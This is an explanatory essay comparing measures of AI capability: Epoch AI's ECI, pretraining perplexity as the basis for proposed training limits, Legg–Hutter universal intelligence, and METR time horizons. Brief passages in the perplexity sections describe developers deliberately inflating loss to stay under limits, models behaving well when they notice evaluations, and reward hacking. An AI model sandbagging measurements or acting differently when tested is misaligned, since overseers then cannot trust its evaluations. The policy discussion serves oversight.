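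Epoch AI compares WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, with ARC-AGI, a set of abstract visual puzzles. Both benchmarks have a difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes differ.

| | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score at capability 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at capability 145 | 49% | 48% |
| Expected score at capability 150 | 59% | 72% |
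| Points needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

ARC-AGI is harder than WeirdML for a model at 140 and easier for a model at 150. Customers still agree on how to rank the models, because expected scores on both tests rise with capability.

If the formula is right, an analyst can also measure capability separately from demand. The analyst estimates C once, from any convenient set of tests, and each customer then works out what that capability is worth for their own mix of tasks. A change in what customers buy would change those values but not the estimate of C. Forecasters and people designing limits on AI development want a measure with this property.

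### Joining tests that few models share

Capability, difficulty and slope can't be observed directly, so in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Anson Ho and colleagues estimated them from benchmark scores. They searched for the values that made the predicted scores as close as possible to the real ones. They estimated 253 values from 1,324 scores, about a fifth of the 6,802 that a full table of their 179 models and 38 benchmarks would have held.

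The missing scores matter less than one might expect, because models that took two tests link them. Meta's LLaMA-7B, from 2023, scored 11% on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. GPT-5 scored 25% on FrontierMath, whose problems are hard even for mathematicians. In Epoch AI's 2025 data, the two models have no test in common among these two and OTIS Mock AIME, a set of competition problems. But the March 2023 version of GPT-4 scored 92% on GSM8K and 1% on OTIS, so OTIS is much harder than GSM8K. GPT-5 mini scored 87% on OTIS and 20% on FrontierMath, so FrontierMath is harder still. Links like these across all the benchmarks put LLaMA-7B at 96 and GPT-5 at 150.

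A link is weak when a model scores close to 0% or 100%. GPT-4 scored 1% on OTIS, and its score would be about the same if OTIS were even harder. Ho and colleagues suspect that this led them to overestimate the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, on which few models had done well.

The method avoids one of the problems with chain-linking. Every model has one capability value, so the gap between the first and third of three models always equals the sum of the two smaller gaps. Within a single fit, the ECI is therefore circular. But Epoch AI refits all the values when new results arrive, so an old model's score may shift slightly even if it hasn't been retested.

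The scores alone do not determine the scale. Adding ten to every capability and difficulty leaves the predictions unchanged, as does doubling them all and halving every slope. Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 (medium reasoning) at 150. Because the zero point is arbitrary, it would be wrong to say that GPT-5 is 15% more capable than Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

Epoch AI now includes a model only if at least four of its scores fall between 10% and 90%. This rule removes models with too little evidence, but the remaining models' missing scores still aren't missing at random, because developers choose which results to publish and may leave out bad ones. Epoch AI tries to limit this bias by running some benchmarks itself and by collecting scores from independent leaderboards, which publish results whether they are good or bad.

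### How certain a score is

In November 2026 Epoch AI changed how it estimates the ECI. Barry (2026) explains in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* that Epoch wanted better-justified uncertainty estimates and the ability to compare models directly.

A Bayesian method starts with a wide range of possible values for every unknown and gives more probability to the values that fit the data well. A standard run of the ECI produces 4,000 complete sets of capabilities, difficulties and slopes. A model's published score is the average of its 4,000 capability values, and its 90% interval leaves out the lowest and highest 5%.

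The method also estimates how noisy each benchmark is. Its formula allows the most noise around a score of 50% and less near 0% and 100%, where scores have little room to vary. It uses no information about a model's release date, developer or computing power, so a steady rise in capability scores over time is a finding rather than an assumption.

The two reference models' scores have no uncertainty because Epoch AI fixes them. Every other model's interval describes its position relative to those two and tends to widen with distance from them. In Epoch AI's figures from September 2026, which predate the Bayesian method, GPT-5.1 scored 149.6 (interval 148.6 to 150.8) and Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5 (159.3 to 165.8). LLaMA-7B's interval ran from 86 to 103.

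Overlapping intervals can make a ranking look less certain than it is. If Epoch AI has misjudged the difficulty of a benchmark that two models took, the error moves both scores in the same direction and affects the gap between them much less. The Bayesian method accounts for this by counting in how many of the 4,000 sets one model scores above the other. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported a 72% probability that GPT-6 Astra is more capable than Claude Opus 5.5, and a 99% probability that it is more capable than Claude Fable 5.1. Switching to this method moved scores by only about one point on average for models stronger than GPT-4.

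These probabilities assume that the formula is correct, so they account for noise in the scores but not for the possibility that models have several abilities. The Bayesian version also allows only positive slopes, so it assumes that no benchmark score falls as general ability rises. A benchmark that has little to do with the others can still get a slope close to zero.

### The slopes are the weights

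Epoch AI uses no data on what people want from AI, so the ECI is weakly independent of demand. It still has weights, which come mainly from the slopes. The simplest case to work through is one where each answer is either right or wrong and we already know each question's difficulty and slope.

1. By the formula, the odds that a model answers a question correctly are e^(α(C − D)).
2. The probability of a whole set of answers is the product of the chances of success on the questions it got right and the chances of failure on those it got wrong. This equals the chance of failing every question, multiplied by the odds for each question it got right.
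3. The chance of failing every question depends on C but not on which answers were right.
4. Multiplying the odds together gives e^(C × S − K). S is the sum of the slopes of the questions the model got right, and K does not involve C.

So the answers affect the estimate of C only through S, the slope-weighted number of correct answers. The most likely value of C is the one for which the expected S equals the actual S. If all the slopes are equal, S is proportional to the number of correct answers. Otherwise, a question with twice the slope of another counts twice as much.

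Suppose three models, P, Q and R, each take three tests of 20 questions. All the questions in a test have the same difficulty and slope.

| | Maths (difficulty 140, slope 0.20) | Coding (difficulty 150, slope 0.10) | Law (difficulty 145, slope 0.05) | Total correct | Slope-weighted sum | Estimated capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 16 | 8 | 10 | 34 | 4.5 | 146.6 |
| Q | 12 | 12 | 14 | 38 | 4.3 | 145.6 |
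| R | 12 | 13 | 16 | 41 | 4.5 | 146.6 |

P's sum is 16 × 0.20 + 8 × 0.10 + 10 × 0.05 = 4.5. A correct maths answer counts as much as two coding answers or four law answers. Q therefore ranks below P, although it does better on two of the three tests and gets four more answers right. R ties with P despite getting seven more answers right, though a law office would much prefer R.

Someone who believes in one general ability would reply that models like R should be rare. For a model at 146.6, the formula predicts about 16 correct answers in maths, 8 in coding and 10 in law, and P got exactly these scores. Each of R's three results is more than two standard deviations from the prediction, so chance probably doesn't explain them. R seems to have an ability in law and coding that one number can't represent.

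If nearly all models are like P, the choice of weights hardly affects the ranking, and the slopes only help us get a more precise estimate from a limited number of answers. But if many models are like R, the slopes determine how much a talent for law should count. So the case for a single ability depends on how well the formula fits real models.

A test has a steep slope if its scores climb quickly as models improve on the other tests. Its slope is shallow if it mixes very easy and very hard tasks, or if success depends on something the other tests don't measure. The number of people who need legal help has no effect on the slope of a law test. The weights therefore don't depend on demand, so a very useful test can have a very small weight.

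The ECI uses average scores on whole benchmarks, so its weights are slightly more complicated. In the original version by Ho and colleagues, with difficulties and slopes held fixed, a benchmark's influence on a model's estimated capability is roughly proportional to α × p × (1 − p), where p is the model's predicted score. A benchmark counts most when a model scores about 50% on it, and very little once the model has nearly mastered it. ARC-AGI counts about 2.6 times as much as WeirdML for a model at 145, but only about a seventh as much for a model at 170, which is close to saturating it. The Bayesian version also gives less weight to noisier benchmarks.

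The weights also depend on how people divide tasks into benchmarks. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would in effect double its weight. Equal-weight price indices have the same flaw. Fitting the formula to individual questions would remove it, because each question would count once. But evaluators often publish only averages, and Ho and colleagues preferred to cover more benchmarks. They also note that users can give extra weight to benchmarks they find more relevant, which would make the index depend on demand again.

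### How well one number predicts

The main evidence for a single ability is that it predicts scores that researchers left out of the fit. Ho and colleagues divided their data into ten parts and predicted each part from the other nine. The predictions explained 86% of the variation in scores, with a typical error of about ten percentage points. That is good for a formula with one number per model, but part of the success comes from knowing which benchmarks are hard. Anyone who knows that FrontierMath is difficult can predict that most models will do badly on it. A stricter check is how well the formula separates models on the same benchmark. On average, it explained 71% of that variation for benchmarks with more than 25 scores and 81% for those with more than 40.

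The researchers also tested the scale against METR's time horizons, which were not among the 38 benchmarks. They used about 60% of the models with known time horizons to fit a straight line from capability to the logarithm of the time horizon, and checked it on the rest. The line explained 85% of the variation, compared with a median of 62% for the 18 single benchmarks that had enough data for the same test. Six of the 18 did better than the combined scale, but with at most 13 models each. The result supports the combined scale over a typical single benchmark. It is weaker evidence for a single ability, because newer models tend to do better on everything, and any two measures that rise over time will be correlated.

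To check how far the results depend on particular tests, Ho and colleagues repeated the analysis 100 times, each time leaving out some benchmarks at random. The best models' yearly gain had a median of 0.54 on the paper's own scale, almost the same as the 0.55 found with all the benchmarks, and 95% of the results fell between 0.43 and 0.64. So the measured pace does not depend on a few tests, at least among the kinds of tests in the pool.

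They then looked for signs that developers train for the tests they advertise. Models scored 0.12 higher on benchmarks whose results leading companies had published than on those the companies had ignored. This difference is about a fifth of a year's progress, and random divisions of the benchmarks often produced gaps nearly as large.

The fit has clear exceptions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, while Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which involves images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse.

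Models with the same ECI can also score very differently on a single test. In Epoch AI's 2025 data, one setting of Claude Opus 4.1 and one of OpenAI's o3-mini both had an ECI of 138.6, but on OTIS Mock AIME Claude scored 40% and o3-mini scored 64%. Epoch AI can convert an ECI value into an expected score on each benchmark, but it warns that individual models may score outside the interval around that estimate. The ECI is therefore useful for tracking AI progress over several years, but it doesn't help a customer much in choosing between two similar models for one kind of work.

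### What a point on the scale means

Epoch AI compares the ECI to an IQ test because the index is meant to capture a broad ability that is useful for many tasks. A highly specialized model may therefore get a low score even if it is very good in its field. Epoch AI says a single ECI value is abstract and has meaning only in comparison with other models' values. Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 when Anthropic released it in November 2026. Bogaart and colleagues put the previous high, by GPT-6 Astra, at 169. The best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so the gap between the two models equals about four months of progress.

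Epoch AI describes the scale as linear, so in theory a rise from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as a rise from 140 to 150. The formula makes this precise, because a ten-point rise multiplies the odds of success on a given benchmark by the same factor whatever the model's starting score. The factor is about 2.2 for WeirdML and about 8 for ARC-AGI.

Equal steps on the ECI will not bring customers equal gains. When the best model moves from 145 to 155, its expected score rises from 48% to 88% on ARC-AGI but only from 49% to 68% on WeirdML. Ten more points raise the ARC-AGI score only to 98%. On a harder test, with a difficulty of 170 and the same slope as ARC-AGI, the score would rise from under 1% to 4% and then to 26% over the same two steps. Steady progress on the ECI would therefore look like a slowdown to a customer with tasks like ARC-AGI's and a speed-up to a customer with the harder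 tasks. Even if a single ability explained every score perfectly, customers would agree about which model was better but not about how much better it was.

The scores also do not show that equal steps on the ECI are equal amounts of ability. If we replaced the ECI with a scale that doubles every 14 ECI points and rewrote the formula to match, every predicted score would stay the same, but the steady yearly gain would become a yearly doubling. Epoch AI recognizes that other measures need not rise linearly with the ECI. When it launched the index, a gain of five points corresponded roughly to a doubling of METR's time horizon, so steady gains in points corresponded to exponential growth in hours.

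## The case for measuring prediction and compression

A scale like the ECI has to combine dozens of tests because models keep saturating them. Advocates of prediction loss would instead test every model on the same task, which is predicting the next token of a text it has never seen. Nobody has to write questions for this test or decide how to mark the answers, and a developer can run it on a base model before any further training.

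### How log-perplexity works

A base model gives a probability to every token that could come next. *Log-perplexity* uses only the probability that the model gave to the token that did come next. For a text of N tokens with probabilities p₁ to p_N, the formula is:

log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

Suppose a line of code has four tokens.

| Token | Probability the model gave it | −ln p |
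|---|---|---|
| First | 50% | 0.69 |
| Second | 25% | 1.39 |
| Third | 80% | 0.22 |
| Fourth | 10% | 2.30 |

The average of the last column is 1.15, and a perfect predictor would score 0. Confident mistakes raise the average sharply. If the model had given the fourth token 1% instead of 10%, the average would be 1.73. *Perplexity* is e raised to the power of the average, here 3.2, so the model's uncertainty was on average equivalent to a choice among 3.2 equally likely tokens.

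A good predictor is also a good compressor, because compression saves space by giving short codes to likely tokens. The best code for a token with probability p takes about −log₂ p bits, so the four tokens above would take 1, 2, 0.3 and 3.3 bits. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, its figure of 0.99 for GPT-3.5 is 1.43 bits per token, and its figure of 0.76 for a recent model is 1.10. The recent model could store the same text in 23% less space.

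Perplexity is one divided by the geometric mean of the probabilities a model assigns to the tokens in a text. The ratio of two models' perplexities is therefore the geometric mean of the gains on each token, weighted equally. Index theory arrives at this kind of constant-weight formula when an index may use only costs. Because the weights are constant, multiplying the ratios between successive models gives exactly the ratio between the first and the last, as long as the test text stays the same.

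### Pachocki's case for perplexity

Jakub Pachocki's post for OpenAI gives a simplified account of how developers build AI. They build a large computer, use it to pretrain a model on a very large body of text, and then draw out the abilities the model already has through prompting, fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. In this account, new abilities come mainly from pretraining, so it is natural to track how well pretraining went. OpenAI has done this for years by measuring perplexity on held-out text.

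Pachocki matches the falling figure to what the models could do. The middle column below converts each figure into the geometric mean probability the model gave to the right token.

| Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the right token | What Pachocki links to it |
|---|---|---|
| About 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 37% | Fluent conversation, the basis of the first ChatGPT |
| About 0.91 (GPT-4) | 40% | Useful step-by-step reasoning, which OpenAI then developed into its reasoning models |
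| About 0.76 (a recent model) | 47% | Groundbreaking results on open problems in mathematics |
| 0.68 to 0.70 (not yet reached) | About 50% | Further transformative abilities, of an unknown kind |

Earlier models followed the same pattern on older test sets. GPT-2 could write coherent paragraphs, and GPT-3 could learn a task from a few examples.

These small changes in average loss can hide large changes on a few tokens. Most tokens in a program, such as a closing bracket or the second half of a variable's name, are easy to predict. Suppose 95% of the tokens are already predicted as well as they can be, and the other 5% depend on understanding what the program is for. For the average to fall by 0.15, the difference between GPT-4 and the model that solved open problems, the loss on the hard tokens would have to fall by 3. That means giving the right token 20 times as much probability as before.

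Perplexity also covers abilities that nobody has thought of testing, whereas a benchmark can detect only the skills its makers put into it. A text corpus contains traces of a great many skills, and a model that predicts the last line of a proof better has probably followed the proof better. Pachocki stresses that nobody could have said in advance which abilities would appear at which level of loss, so loss is a poor guide to what the next model will do. But loss is useful for limiting development, because a limit based on it would apply even if the next dangerous ability is one that evaluators aren't looking for.

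Pachocki's proposal for common limits follows from this. The first limit would be based on perplexity and other measurements. Developers could go beyond it after reaching a milestone, such as a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which check the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. By the time developers first use models in the 0.68 to 0.70 range, they should also have shared standards for evaluating them and for attacking each other's safety arguments. Pachocki expects that by then today's auditing methods will work less well and models will more often recognize when they are being tested.

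The proposal also rests on a forecast that AI models may soon make discoveries in pretraining research as quickly as they have in mathematics. Pachocki thinks many such advances could conceivably come in quick succession as early as 2027. A limit on loss would apply equally to improvements found by people and by AI systems, including better algorithms, which a limit on computing power would miss. Cotra and Denain (2026) calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that OpenAI's loss has already been falling about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. Pachocki attributes most of that change to long-term research and spending on computing, and only a smaller part to automation.

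### The test text supplies the weights

Perplexity is weakly independent of demand, but it still has task weights. Each kind of text counts in proportion to its number of tokens in the test set, and the people who built the test set chose which texts to include.

Suppose a test set contains only code and legal prose, and two models have these losses:

| | Loss on code | Loss on legal prose | Average if half the tokens are code | Average if 90% are code |
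|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 0.80 | 2.00 | 1.40 | 0.92 |
| Model Y | 0.90 | 1.80 | 1.35 | 0.99 |

Y is ahead on the balanced test set, and X is ahead on the one that is mostly code. The order changes when code makes up two-thirds of the tokens. The mathematics of prediction doesn't determine what share of the tokens should be code.

OpenAI's published figures come from the company's own codebase. Pachocki chose it because OpenAI relies most on these numbers today to judge its pretraining. That is sensible for a company whose models write a lot of software, but it gives code all of the weight. Pachocki also says that predicting code is a poor proxy for the general abilities of GPT-2 and GPT-3, given their training text, and that general text would still be informative for comparing them with modern models. A series that runs back to GPT-2 therefore needs a different test set from the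 one OpenAI finds most useful now, and switching between the two changes how much each kind of text counts.

A model also gets a lower perplexity if it was trained on text like the test text. Patel and Han (2026) ran into this problem in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, when they tried to measure how much of the progress in pretraining came from better data and how much from better models. They trained small models on combinations of the publicly known training recipe and the public data corpus of each year from 2019 to 2025. They could not compare these models by their loss on a fixed text, because the training data differed from model to model. Instead they used OLMES, a set of ten fairly easy benchmarks, and accepted noisier results.

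With the largest amount of computing tested, better data had improved efficiency 12-fold and better recipes 3.7-fold. The models were small, and frontier developers may have found a different balance. But if most progress comes from changing the data, results on a fixed test text are hard to interpret. A developer that adds more code to its training data will do better on a test made of code, and part of the fall in loss will reflect little more than familiarity with that kind of text.

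### Tokens and the unknown floor

Perplexity is also hard to compare between models, because it is an average per token and developers cut text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each giving it a probability whose logarithm is −99. If the first model's tokenizer cuts the passage into 100 tokens and the second's cuts it into 130, their log-perplexities are 0.99 and 0.76. That difference is as large as the one between GPT-3.5 and the model that solved open mathematics problems.

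This affects the proposed limits. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, pointed out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so a simple comparison would make Anthropic's models look much closer to any fixed limit. OpenAI employees replied that the company had not made a specific proposal and that adjusting for the difference was not hard.

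They are right about the adjustment. An evaluator can divide the total bits by the number of bytes in the text instead of the number of tokens. If the passage above takes up 400 bytes, both models need about 143 bits to encode it, or 0.36 bits per byte. Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI work, suggested this unit when the company published its own result, in a statement that the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz quotes on thezvi. Microsoft's MAI-2 Base scored 0.819 on OpenAI's test set. The two companies' figures are directly comparable because Microsoft uses the same tokenizer and had OpenAI's permission to use the test set. Suleyman called that access a special case. Most companies would need to agree on the contents of a shared test set.

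The other difficulty is that nobody knows how low the loss can go, and no change of unit removes it. Even a perfect reader could not predict all of a text. For example, a programmer might have called a variable "total" or "sum", and nothing earlier in the file determines which. The average amount of this uncertainty is the *entropy* of the text, and the loss cannot go below it. Pachocki says that OpenAI does not know the entropy of its codebase, and expects smaller gains in perplexity to correspond to larger leaps in intelligence as models approach that limit.

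If the floor is 0.40, a fall from 0.76 to 0.69 would remove about a fifth of a model's remaining distance to it. If the floor is 0.60, the same fall would remove more than two-fifths. A limit at 0.69 could therefore come early or late on the way to the floor. The unknown floor also means that we can't treat log-perplexity as an interval scale of ability, since a fall of 0.07 near the floor would be a bigger achievement than the same fall further away. Loss can measure how much better one model predicts a text than another, in bits, but we need another measure to relate those bits to ability.

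### What the loss misses

The biggest gap in the measure, as Pachocki points out, is that writing out a chain of reasoning before answering makes models far more capable but doesn't change their perplexity. Reinforcement learning comes after pretraining, so its gains don't appear in the base model's loss either. Oxford AIGI's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* describes a period when developers made little progress in scaling up pretraining and turned instead to large amounts of reinforcement learning on already pretrained models. OpenAI's o1, o3 and GPT-5 came from this shift. GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, differ little in OpenAI's figures, as Mowshowitz notes, so anyone tracking only the loss would have seen a long pause in progress.

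In the reply to Pachocki, Kaplan grants that loss can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but also sets it against the AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the ECI. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports these figures from it:

| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 |
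| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Nearly the same for all three Claude models | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | Nearly the same for all three Claude models | 133 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Nearly the same for all three Claude models | 140 |

GPT-4o and o3 differ by 22 points on the AECI but have almost the same loss. If an AECI point is worth about the same as a point on the public ECI, that gap equals more than a year and a half of progress at the recent pace. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of the gap to reinforcement learning.

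GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four OpenAI models but scores 12 points below o3. A loss limit anywhere between 0.876 and 0.902 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3.

The table still gives some evidence that loss is informative. GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o are the only OpenAI models in it without the long reasoning training that produced o1 and o3, and the one with the lower loss has the higher score. According to Faisal, Kaplan says that loss tends to set a lower bound on a model's abilities but no upper bound. Pachocki thinks the ability behind o3's extra 22 points was already latent in the base model and reinforcement learning only brought it out. That may be true, but the loss did not show how much was latent. Nobody knows how much more ability better training could bring out of a base model with a loss of 0.90. A measure of what AI can do has to count abilities when models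 acquire them in usable form, and loss alone can't do that.

The Claude and OpenAI comparisons also show a weakness in Pachocki's evidence. The link between 0.76 and the mathematics results comes from models that improved in many ways at once. Mowshowitz accepts Pachocki's account of those results but doubts that lower perplexity caused them, since everything about the models was improving over time. To separate the effect of lower loss from that of reinforcement learning, a developer would have to compare base models with different losses after the same reinforcement learning, and models with the same loss after different amounts of it. Kaplan's figures include only a few comparisons of the second kind.

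Kaplan's second drawback is that developers can game the measure. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of the reply, explains that a developer can change the figure by how it sets up training or formats the evaluation. Developers want the benchmark scores they advertise to look good, but a developer close to a limit would want its loss to look bad, which is easier to arrange. For example, it could leave out of the training data whatever most resembles the test text. Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Davidmanheim's post, thought it would surely be easy to raise perplexity while barely reducing the abilities that matter. Davidmanheim agreed that a developer could sabotage its result on a given data set, but thought perplexity was harder to game than most of the alternatives. They can both be right, since a benchmark score is also easy to lower on purpose.

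Kaplan's third drawback is that developers who could not lower the loss any further would have a reason to pretrain smaller models and apply more reinforcement learning to them. That might be less safe, because a badly designed reward can teach a model to chase the score or to pursue goals its developers never intended. Anthropic's figures are consistent with this concern. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report on the reply, lists automated misalignment scores that fall as the pretrained model gets larger, from 3.19 for Claude Haiku 5.5 to 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2. Kaplan warns that larger models are also more aware of evaluations, so part of the improvement may come from models behaving well when they notice a test. Lorica reports another objection, that laboratories could use a pause in pretraining to look for better ways to train.

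Kaplan would still share loss data, but would base any limits on several measures. According to Faisal, these are a capability score taken after all training (such as the ECI), direct tests of whether a model can evade the systems that monitor it, and an estimate of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Auditors working inside the companies would check results for models that outsiders cannot use. Developers would also wait a set period before using a new frontier model internally to build its successor.

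Kaplan's proposal openly changes the weights used to measure progress. The ECI's weights come from its slopes, while the other two measures each track one ability, chosen because it matters for keeping AI under human control. Pachocki's measure gives those abilities no special weight, and its value for safety depends on the hope that a lower loss will go with all the dangerous abilities at once. Neither Kaplan's weights nor Pachocki's reflect what customers buy, but Kaplan's do depend on a judgment about which abilities are important.

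### Averaging over every possible task

Every corpus gives more weight to some tasks than to others, but in prediction, weighting all possible tasks equally would give the best score to a model that has learned nothing. Suppose a text is a string of zeros and ones, and every possible string has the same weight. Whatever symbols have appeared so far, the next one is 0 in half of the strings that begin that way and 1 in the other half. A model that always gives 50% to each symbol has a log-perplexity of ln 2, or 0.69. A model that has found a pattern and gives 90% to one symbol gets 0.11 when it is right and 2.30 when it is wrong, for a worse average of 1.20.

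In the 1990s, David Wolpert and William Macready proved related results known as the *no-free-lunch theorems*. One concerns methods that search for the input that gives an unknown function its best value, such as the most profitable setting of a machine. Averaged equally over every possible function on a finite set of points, all search methods that never try the same point twice perform the same. Wolpert proved a similar result for learning from examples. Averaged equally over every rule that could have produced the data, all learning methods make the same proportion of mistakes on unseen yes-or-no questions.

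The theorems hold because nearly all possible tasks have no learnable pattern, so they do not mean that all AI systems are equally good in practice. For instance, fewer than one in a thousand strings of a given length can come from a program more than ten bits shorter than the string. Weighting every possible task equally therefore puts most of the weight on noise, and any measure that separates a good system from a bad one has to favour some tasks over others.

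Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed favouring the simple ones. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007) they defined the intelligence of an agent π as:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ that a computer could simulate

An *environment* is anything an agent can act in that gives it observations and rewards, such as a game, a market or a prediction test. V(π, μ) is the total reward that agent π can expect in environment μ, with rewards scaled so that the total never exceeds a fixed maximum. K(μ) is the environment's *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates it. An environment whose shortest program is 10 bits long has a weight of 1/1,024, and one whose shortest program is 20 bits long has a weight of about one in a million.

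The formula expresses an informal definition that Legg and Hutter reached after surveying some 70 others. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) quotes it as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". The preference for simple environments rewards agents that follow Occam's razor by trying simple explanations first. It also keeps the sum of the weights to no more than 1, whereas equal positive weights would add up to infinity because there are infinitely many environments. The score then equals the agent's expected reward in a single mixture of all environments, with the weights serving as probabilities.

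*Tests of Machine Intelligence* (2007) claims as a further advantage that the definition is not anthropocentric, because it refers only to computation and complexity. If that were right, the definition would measure general ability independently of human priorities. It is not a practical test, because no program can calculate the Kolmogorov complexity of every environment, so evaluators could at best approximate it. Even if they could calculate it exactly, the difficulty of measuring AI progress without deciding which tasks matter would remain.

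The length of a program depends on the language it is written in. Legg and Hutter's programs run on a *reference machine*, a universal Turing machine, which is an idealized computer that can run any program. Changing the reference machine changes every K. This matters little for most uses of Kolmogorov complexity, because any universal machine can imitate any other with a translation program, so complexities on the two machines differ by at most a fixed number of bits, whatever object we measure. *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence*, the first version of the proposal, relies on this fact and fixes one machine.

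But the weights are powers of two, so a fixed number of bits becomes a fixed factor, and the factor can be enormous. A 20-bit difference in complexity can multiply or divide a weight by about a million. The following construction uses this to give nearly all of the usable weight to one task:

1. Take any universal machine and choose a favourite environment, such as a coding test.
2. Build a new machine that simulates the coding test when its program is the single bit 0.
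3. If the program begins with twenty 1s, the new machine ignores them and runs the rest exactly as the old machine would. It can still run everything, so it is universal.
4. On the new machine the coding test has a complexity of 1 and a weight of 1/2. Every other environment has become 20 bits more complex, and their combined weight is less than one in a million.

Suppose one agent earns 0.9 on the coding test and 0.2 on a legal test, while another earns 0.3 and 0.8. On the machine above, the first agent scores about 0.45 and the second about 0.15. If we build the machine around the legal test instead, the first scores about 0.10 and the second about 0.40. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) states the general result that we can choose a reference machine to make an agent's score follow its value in any single environment as closely as we like.

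Jan Leike and Marcus Hutter, one of the measure's two inventors, took the point further in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015). They concluded that Legg–Hutter intelligence is entirely subjective, because the ranking of agents depends on the choice of machine. They also proved that every way of behaving is Pareto optimal across the set of all computable environments. No agent is at least as good as another in every environment and better in one, because for any agent, some environment rewards exactly what it does. A system that is better at every task would rank higher for every customer, but no system can be better at every task unless somebody shortens the list to exclude some computable tasks.

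*Universal Agent Mixtures and the Geometry of Intelligence* (2023) defines a *weighted intelligence measure* as any weighted sum of the values an agent achieves across environments, with no negative weights. Universal intelligence is one such measure, with weights that come from program length. Another could use a customer's spending shares as weights.

One suggestion is to choose the universal machine with the fewest internal states. The resulting index would be weakly independent, and nobody could adjust it to favour a chosen task. But it would give almost no weight to any particular task people want done. An environment whose shortest program takes 1,000 bits, about as much as a 125-character message, has a weight of about 1 in 10^301. A faithful simulation of one law office and its clients would surely need a far longer program, so its weight would be far smaller.

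## The case for measuring in human time and cost

Universal intelligence weights a task by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it, which leaves everyday work with almost no weight. Other researchers measure a task's size by the time a person needs to do it. If a coding task takes a skilled person two hours and a legal answer takes half an hour, the coding task counts as four times as large, even if customers value the legal answer more or stop buying it.

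People who favour measuring tasks in human time hope to put very different kinds of work on one scale without asking what anyone would pay for them. The scale has no upper end, so evaluators can in principle add longer tasks as models improve without changing units. Most people also have a sense of what a two-hour task is, while hardly anyone has a sense of what 150 points on the ECI or a log-perplexity of 0.76 means.

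### How METR calculates a time horizon

METR's time horizon is the best-known measure of this kind. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* and calculated it in three steps:

1. They timed skilled people on a set of 170 tasks. The shortest took seconds, such as picking out the shell script from four file names. One of the longer ones, at eight hours, was to make a program for testing trading strategies run about 30 times faster. Professionals made more than 800 attempts, totalling 2,529 hours. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful attempts, although the researchers had to estimate the length of 21 tasks themselves.
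2. They ran each AI agent, meaning a model plus the software that lets it use tools, about eight times on each task. They marked every run as a success or a failure. Where a task had a continuous score, the pass mark represented human performance.
3. They fitted a curve that relates an agent's chance of success to the length of the task, and read off the length at which the chance is 50%.

The curve has this formula:

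chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(ln h − ln t)))

Here t is the task's length for a person, h is the agent's time horizon and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. An agent with a two-hour horizon and a β of 0.86 would have these chances:

| Task length for a person | Agent's chance of success |
|---|---|
| 24 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 64% |
| 2 hours | 50% |
| 4 hours | 36% |
| 10 hours | 20% |

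The formula has the same form as the ECI's, with ln h in place of capability and ln t in place of difficulty, but Epoch AI estimates difficulty from the models' own scores, while METR takes it from human working times. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) explain in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that Epoch AI can combine many benchmarks because it doesn't tie them to an outside unit, but that its index is harder to interpret.

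A two-hour horizon means that an agent is predicted to succeed at about half of the tasks that take a person two hours. The agent itself usually needs less time, since agents are typically several times faster than people at the tasks they complete. Its chance of success also varies between tasks of the same length. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third and had mixed results on the rest. Two customers with equally long tasks could therefore get very different value from it.

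### From seconds to working days

In 2025 Kwa and colleagues estimated horizons of two seconds for GPT-2, released in 2019, and 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3. Over that period the horizon doubled every 207 days, with a confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. They were more confident in this rate than in any single model's horizon, because a sample of unusually easy or hard tasks would shift every model's estimate in the same direction. If the trend continued, models would reach a 50% success rate on month-long software tasks between mid-2028 and mid-2031.

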